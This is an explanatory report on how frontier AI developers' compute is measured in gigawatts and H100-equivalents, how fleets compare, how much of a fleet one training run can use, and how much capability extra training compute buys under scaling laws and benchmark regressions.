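# Whether tens of gigawatts of compute decide the race to train frontier AI, and how cloud providers can hedge the bet

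## What is a gigawatt of AI compute, and who has how many?

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a small group of companies known as frontier developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX. All of them need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models. The industry calls the computing power of these chips compute, and developers now usually state it as the electric power drawn by the data centres that house them, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts.

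OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company plans for 30 GW by 2030. Much of the money comes from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that own data centres and rent out their capacity. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts the capital expenditures of those four and Meta at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion from them in 2027. Part of the motive is a belief that the developer with the most compute will have the best models. Testing that belief requires a way to compare fleets made up of different chips.

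### From operations to watts

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. They measure the size of a training run, the computation that produces one model, in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second when it works with low-precision, 8-bit numbers.

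The research group Epoch AI, which produces the most detailed public estimates of AI hardware, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. To convert other chips, it divides their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it relies on the specification sheet and leaves out memory, networking and idle time. These limitations matter a good deal for some work, such as running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

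Watts are an even looser measure. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but the chip's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment brings that to about 1,450. Cooling and power conversion add more, and as a rule of thumb a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Companies often do not say whether their gigawatts cover the whole facility or only the computing equipment (the "IT power"). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that an Anthropic site in Louisiana has 330 megawatts of total facility power and 245 megawatts of IT power.

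Chip generations differ as well. The figures below follow from the chip specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Chips | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 ("Hopper") | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| Google's TPU fleet (v5 and later) | varies | varies | 1.01 million |
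| Nvidia GB200 ("Blackwell") | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1.21 million |

A gigawatt of GB200s therefore delivers about three-quarters more computation than a gigawatt of H100s.

To convert OpenAI's 1.9 GW into a number of chips, Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance that the company meant IT power and, after small allowances for error, arrives at a median of 1,950 MW. It then estimates which chips used that power. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the megawatts OpenAI added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of about three months for installation. It divides the megawatts for each type of chip by the watts per chip to get the number of chips, then weights the chips by speed to get a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At peak speed, that is about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP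 per second. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour, gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to lend the first estimate some support.

By the same method, OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. In two years, its electrical power grew almost tenfold and its computing power about seventeenfold.

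### What the chips do

Some of this compute goes to research and training. A model first learns from a very large body of data, which is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The final run produces the model that the company releases or uses. Companies also run many experiments besides the final run, and only part of a fleet ever works on a single model.

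The rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model. Most people use inference as customers, when a chatbot answers them, but developers also run models for their own staff. That internal use is growing quickly at OpenAI, where Epoch AI estimates that the value of researchers' work with coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

Two developers with equal gigawatts can put quite different amounts of compute into better models, because they divide their fleets differently. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the share that served customers at 27% at most. At least 66% went to training, research and internal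 use, a total that Anthropic does not break down.

Developers can also get different results from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by last year's standard.

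### Who has how much

Developers use gigawatts to describe running machines, capacity under contract and capacity they hope to have. Only running machines can train or serve a model, and the best comparison of running machines is from the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI then had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, but the uncertainty is large enough that the order could be reversed. Google as a company owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, far more than OpenAI used, but it rents many of its chips to outside customers and needs others for products such as search and advertising. DeepMind's share of Google's running chips is a guess, between a third and two-thirds. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements may use half of its compute. The five developers in the comparison together probably used less than half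 of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Spending is some of the best evidence of who has how much compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in November that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Its third-quarter spending in 2026 comes to about $40 billion a year, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. The gap has clearly narrowed, though this comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's, because OpenAI is growing rapidly and its spending late in the year must be above its average for the year, and because Anthropic may be paying SpaceX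 a large premium.

Anthropic has committed to rent or lease about 15 GW over the coming years. A funding announcement on the website of its investor GIC lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Much of this is binding. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September included at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of which cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. By November, obligations and planned investments totaled $895 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

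OpenAI's total is harder to work out. In April 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States, originally set for 2029. Most of this was capacity under contract, including 3 GW signed in the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that OpenAI had meanwhile turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November it signed a six-year contract for 457 MW of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). OpenAI aims to have 30 GW by 2030, more than it had secured when it set out that figure in April. At that point it had identified just over 8 GW, and a source told Kim that another 14 GW was in sight.

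Such plans often slip. Tangermann’s *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* cites reporting that developers have delayed or cancelled roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States. Fakti’s *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI’s chief executive, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders.

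Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, SpaceX owns most of its machines. It reported 1.4 GW of installed chips at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, gives the chip counts that Elon Musk posted in September. At Epoch AI's ratings, these come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the total would reach about 3.3 million by late December if every batch on Musk's schedule arrives. SpaceX rents much of this capacity to competitors. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, so adding the two companies' gigawatts together counts some chips twice. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips starting in October.

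The clearest sign of Google's growth in compute is the number of TPUs shipped by its supplier, Broadcom. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, though Anthropic is also a large user of TPUs.

| Developer | In use at end of 2025, million H100-equivalents (90% range) | Running in 2026 | Under contract | Ambition or outside projection | Sources |
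|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19), from 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW forecast for year-end | 10 GW in the US (April); lease of a 10 GW campus (August) | Ambition: 30 GW by 2030 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI, The Decoder, Deutscher, Kim |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | No separate figure | Google rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX | No separate figure | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72), from about 1.4 GW | About 5 GW projected for year-end | About 15 GW | Projection: 9.5 GW in 2027, over 15 GW in 2028 | Epoch AI, Parekh |
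| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 1.6 GW at Meta's Hyperion site, not all necessarily for the laboratory | Meta rents from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Ambition: 5 GW at Hyperion | Epoch AI, Heffernan |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 1.4 GW at SpaceX in June, partly rented out | SpaceX is mainly a lessor | Ambition: 10 GW around Memphis | Epoch AI, Heffernan |

### The claim that compute decides

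In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of compute at the end of 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI wrote that even against the top of that range, "our ramp is materially ahead and widening".

The memo contains two separate arguments. Most of the passages Kim quotes are about customers. Compute is "now a product constraint", so a developer that runs short must ration its service or raise prices, while one with plenty can serve hundreds of millions of people. The other argument, which Tangermann quotes, is about the models: "Each new generation of infrastructure lets us train more capable models". The first argument could hold without the second, because a company could win customers by having its service available even if its models were no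 better than anyone else's.

Anthropic replied mildly in a statement to Bloomberg, citing a new agreement with Google and Broadcom, its largest compute commitment at the time, as part of "our disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more critical in December 2025, complaining of competitors who "pull the risk dial too far".

Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it accepts at least the argument about customers. Within weeks of the memo, it had promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) presented the deal as an answer to Anthropic's rivals and added that compute would most likely determine who wins. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that the availability of compute would be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI. As a result,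 projections for Anthropic are now about 5 GW for the end of 2026 and 9.5 GW for 2027, both above the range OpenAI forecast in the memo.

Whether compute decides the race also depends on what winning means. Here, a decisive advantage is a lead in capability that rivals cannot close before the leader makes it permanent. A lead of some months can bring in a great deal of revenue without being decisive, if rivals catch up before the leader acts to stop them.

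When companies multiply their compute every year, a large gap between them can amount to a lag of only a few months. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had almost 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's compute had more than quadrupled during that year, and at a steady rate of growth it would have passed Anthropic's year-end level only about three months earlier. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, and Anthropic has 9.5 GW by then, Anthropic would again be about three months behind in power. If Anthropic instead has the 7 to 8 GW that OpenAI predicted for it, the lag would be about six months.

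## How much of a giant fleet can train a single model?

Comparisons of total gigawatts include the chips that serve customers and run experiments, which make up much of each fleet. The remaining chips can train one model together only if they exchange results fast enough and the developer has enough data for them to process.

### Experiments take most of the research compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, took only 9.6% of it. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that models write.

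Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported their R&D compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the models that each company released in the twelve months beginning one quarter later and divided the FLOP of each run by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour in practice. They then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

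These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The shares also measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Still, final runs took less than a quarter of the budget at each of the three companies, even though their budgets differ more than twentyfold.

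R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if final runs again took a tenth of that half, they used about 5% of the fleet's compute over the year. Their share at a given moment can be higher because developers concentrate runs in time. A single three-month run that used all of that 5% would occupy about a fifth of the fleet while it lasted. *Scaling Intelligence*, an earlier white paper by Epoch AI with the electricity research institute EPRI, gave a higher estimate, with AI power demand split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The spending data deserve more weight because they come from individual companies, but a tenth and a third are reasonable low and high assumptions for the share of a fleet used in one run.

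OpenAI had to weigh these uses against each other at the start of 2025, when it had around 500,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimated that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months and called this "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. By the end of 2025, however, 250,000 H100s would have been only about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet.

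Anthropic's final runs have been smaller still. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published its pretraining record. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A run of that size needs fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days if the chips work at 30% of their peak speed. That is under 2% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Even at 5% of peak speed, the run would need only about a tenth of the fleet. The largest Claude models may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic evidently reached the frontier several times without committing a large share of its chips to one run.

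### A 10 GW run on paper

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that uses all of a 10 GW fleet. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs needs about 196 kilowatts, including its share of networking, cooling and power conversion, so 10 GW can power about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack peaks at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which gives the fleet a peak of about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second.

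Chips never train at their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that goes into training is called utilisation, and in the runs Epoch AI has studied it was between 17% and 55%. The example assumes 30% and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

2 × 10²² FLOP per second × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run when Epoch AI made the calculation. The next table shows how much compute is available if only part of the fleet trains the model, at the same utilisation and for the same duration.

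| Share of the 10 GW fleet | GPUs in the run | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 million | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 |
| A third | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 33 |
| A tenth | 370,000 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |

The share of its fleet that a company commits to one training run can outweigh a large difference in gigawatts. A company with 30 GW of the same chips that puts a tenth of them into a run gets 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A rival with 10 GW that commits a third gets slightly more. The larger company would still have far more compute left for customers and experiments, but its biggest model would have no advantage in training compute.

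### Keeping the chips in step

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. The chips must combine their gradients and apply the same change before the next step begins, or their copies of the model will diverge.

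Engineers can divide this work in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among chips, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different chips. Both require chips to exchange a lot of data, which is one reason developers want them close together. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The groups then need to exchange gradients only once per step, so they can be much farther apart.

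Epoch AI's example uses data parallelism to train one model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect them. Whether this works depends on how long each training step takes and how much of that time is spent on communication between sites.

The length of a step depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, but tokens beyond the critical batch size add little. In published experiments, this critical size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolates that it would be 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. That run would need about 1.8 million sequential steps, each taking at most 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows gradient exchange to add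 5% to this, or about a quarter of a second.

The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits for each, its gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). A connection of 6 petabits per second can send them in about 190 milliseconds, and light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, for a total of a little under 220 milliseconds. Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data-centre buildings and about $150 billion for the racks.

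The plan depends much more on the batch size than on the price of fibre. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the size Epoch AI extrapolates. If 63 million were also the limit for the 10 GW run, it would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. Exchanging gradients would then lengthen training by about 80%, unless engineers could overlap the exchange with the calculations. Adding chips would help little, because it would shorten the calculations but not the exchange.

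More chips also mean more failures. If each GPU fails once every five years on average, a run on 3.7 million GPUs will lose one about every 43 seconds. With a tenth of the GPUs, the interval is about seven minutes. Long-distance links add further points of failure. A failure can hold up the whole run, since the other chips cannot complete the step alone. Engineers keep spare machines ready and regularly save the model's state so that they can resume from the last copy, but the lost time lowers utilisation. In its example, Epoch AI assumes that coordination within each site is solved and takes its 30% figure from much smaller runs, so the figure may be optimistic for millions of chips.

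Developers have so far tried multi-site training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In June 2026 Epoch AI described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. Microsoft plans to link its large AI data centres in different regions for training. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large site wherever they can get the power, partly because a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

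### Data, memory and time

The 10 GW run would also need far more data than any known model has used. It would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model for which Epoch AI had training details, used a little over 30 trillion. A developer can reduce the need for data by training a larger model with the same compute. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, meaning a parameter the model uses to process that token. Epoch AI's model has 4 trillion active parameters and trains on 500 tokens per active parameter. The usual rule of thumb for getting the most out of training compute is 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with about 20 trillion active parameters on 400 trillion tokens.

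That is still more than ten times Behemoth's data, and the larger model would need five times as much computation for every word it produced after training. Even a run using a tenth of the fleet would need more than 600 trillion tokens, at 500 tokens per active parameter. Developers can repeat data or generate more of it, and Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a real 10 GW run to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

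Memory becomes a constraint once the model is finished. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 72 trillion parameters takes up 72 terabytes, while a rack of GB200s has about 14 terabytes of fast memory. One copy of the model would fill more than five racks before storing any data from users' conversations, and communication between racks is slower than within them. The developer could accept slower and more expensive answers, wait for racks with more memory, or keep the large model in-house and use it to train smaller ones. It is harder to justify using the whole fleet to train a model that few customers can use for the first year.

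Developers cannot make up for a small share of the fleet simply by training for longer. With a tenth of the 10 GW fleet, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 1,000 days. Frontier runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, and many now exceed 100 days. Epoch AI and EPRI expect them to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, because fast innovation favours short cycles.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date, and its training run has to use the methods and chips available when it starts. If these improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *T* years has an effective compute proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. If methods alone become three times as efficient every year, the best length is about 11 months. If the computing power available for the run also triples every year, the best length falls to about five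 and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would then get a better model on the same date by starting later, with better methods and more chips.

### How large could a single run be in 2030?

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They start from training compute growing four to five times a year. More efficient chips and somewhat longer runs offset part of this, so power grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. If OpenAI reaches its ambition of 30 GW by 2030, a 4 GW run would use 13% of its fleet and a 16 GW run would use more than half.

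The lower end of the forecast looks more plausible. The forecast extrapolates from past growth and does not model in detail whether companies can obtain the power. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the largest run in Epoch AI's database of models, which drew just over 100 MW as of August 2026. That record would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach 4 GW at the end of 2030, and more than threefold a year to reach 16 GW. The database may be missing larger runs, since developers now disclose little about their training. But the small size of most Claude runs in 2026 also gives reason to doubt that every leading developer is still multiplying its final runs by four or five each year.

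Single sites are also well below 4 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the IT power of the three largest in November: 1,037 MW at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic; 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2; and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The largest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. A run of 4 GW or more would therefore have to span several of these sites, unless a larger campus, such as the 10 GW one OpenAI has leased from SB Energy, is ready in time.

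Even so, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. That is slightly faster than the nine-month doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the performance of leading systems. But Epoch AI expects no site to offer meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

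At 30% utilisation, the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a little more than a tenth of what the 10 GW fleet in Epoch AI's example could perform. The completed Fairwater site, if it used GB200s throughout, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or nearly a third of the fleet's total. These are upper limits, because companies often divide a site between several users and purposes. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

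Construction delays push these dates back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, at least half a year earlier than the current estimate. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Grid connections can take longer. In the United States, requests for connections of 200 MW or more have taken over 55 months to process, and some companies have installed their own generators to avoid the wait.

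OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to the delays by looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW to meet current demand, as Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's 23-site plan has 300 MW. Renting dozens of small sites adds to a developer's total gigawatts and lets it serve more customers, but adds little capacity for its largest pretraining run.

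### Reinforcement learning can use scattered chips

Small sites are much more useful for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The model makes many graded attempts at each task, and most of the computation is the inference that produces them. Developers have good reason to spend compute this way, since reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. As Kaplan points out, pretraining measurements alone can miss this improvement.

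In reinforcement learning, the machines that produce attempts do not have to exchange gradients every few seconds. They need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text and scores. Sending 72 terabytes of parameters takes about ten minutes at one terabit per second, a six-thousandth of the capacity that Epoch AI's pretraining network needs. If the tasks take hours and attempts by a slightly outdated copy are still useful, a 30 MW site hundreds of kilometres away can contribute to the same model as a gigawatt campus. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, but developers then need many tasks that they can grade reliably.

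A developer can therefore use a larger share of its fleet for one model, but each chip performs fewer operations. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 10% utilisation, the entire 10 GW fleet would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, the same as a third of the fleet would at 30%. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, because each round of learning builds on attempts by a recent version of the model. If a task takes an AI agent ten hours, more chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make any attempt finish sooner.

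Using more of the fleet for reinforcement learning also leaves less for customers, because both need chips for inference. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available.

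## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

A developer that puts ten times as much compute into a training run as its closest rival should get a better model. Researchers measure the improvement in several ways, and it can look small or large depending on the measure. The oldest measure is how well a model predicts text.

### The scaling law for pretraining

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. At a loss of 1.9, the model gives the right token a probability of about 15% on average (geometric mean).

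Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how the loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of its data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

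Training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and did better on a wide range of tests.

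Researchers still use this approach widely, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but the original numbers in the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and repeated the fit. It turned out that the original team's software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is:

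*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. For a given budget, their sum is smallest when moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer helps. This happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. The two terms therefore keep the same proportion as the budget grows. Combined with *C* = 6*ND*, this means that *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)), or about the square root of compute, and that the reducible loss shrinks as

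*C*^(−αβ/(α+β)) = *C*^(−0.178)

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, multiplying it by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66. Halving the reducible loss takes almost 50 times the compute.

The total loss falls much less. The formula gives a best possible loss of 1.912 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.880 at 10²⁶, so the average probability of the right token rises from 14.8% to 15.3%. Both losses are long extrapolations, since even training a model with 16 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes only about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The floor, *E*, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about half the reducible loss the formula predicts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

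### Why loss is not capability

Customers want a model that can write software or answer a medical question, and the formula does not predict when a model will be able to do so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still considers loss the best guide to progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own test text. (These figures are not comparable with those above, because loss depends on the test text.) OpenAI's models developed what Pachocki calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

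Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. IT之家 reports figures from Kaplan, who compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, with hardly any change in loss, and reinforcement learning can produce such gains.

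A lower loss doesn't always reflect more compute, either. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and the company credits long-term research as well as investment in compute. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period. Some of the pattern may be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and its test set is small.

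### What test scores show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, skipped loss and related compute directly to test scores. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as 6*ND* and fitted this regression:

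ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ *C* + period + developer + residual

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for scores leveling off near 0% and 100%. The period term captures methods that the whole field shares, and the developer term captures what a company does better than small developers with the same compute. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

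Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. For a model that scores 50%, the odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%. Three times more compute adds 0.38 and would raise the same model's score to about 59%. A model that scores 90% would reach only 95% with ten times more compute.

The return may be lower at the frontier. For the 61 larger models from major developers, which are the most like those in the race, the coefficient is only 0.47, so ten times more compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%. However, the sample is small, and the margins of error of the two coefficients overlap.

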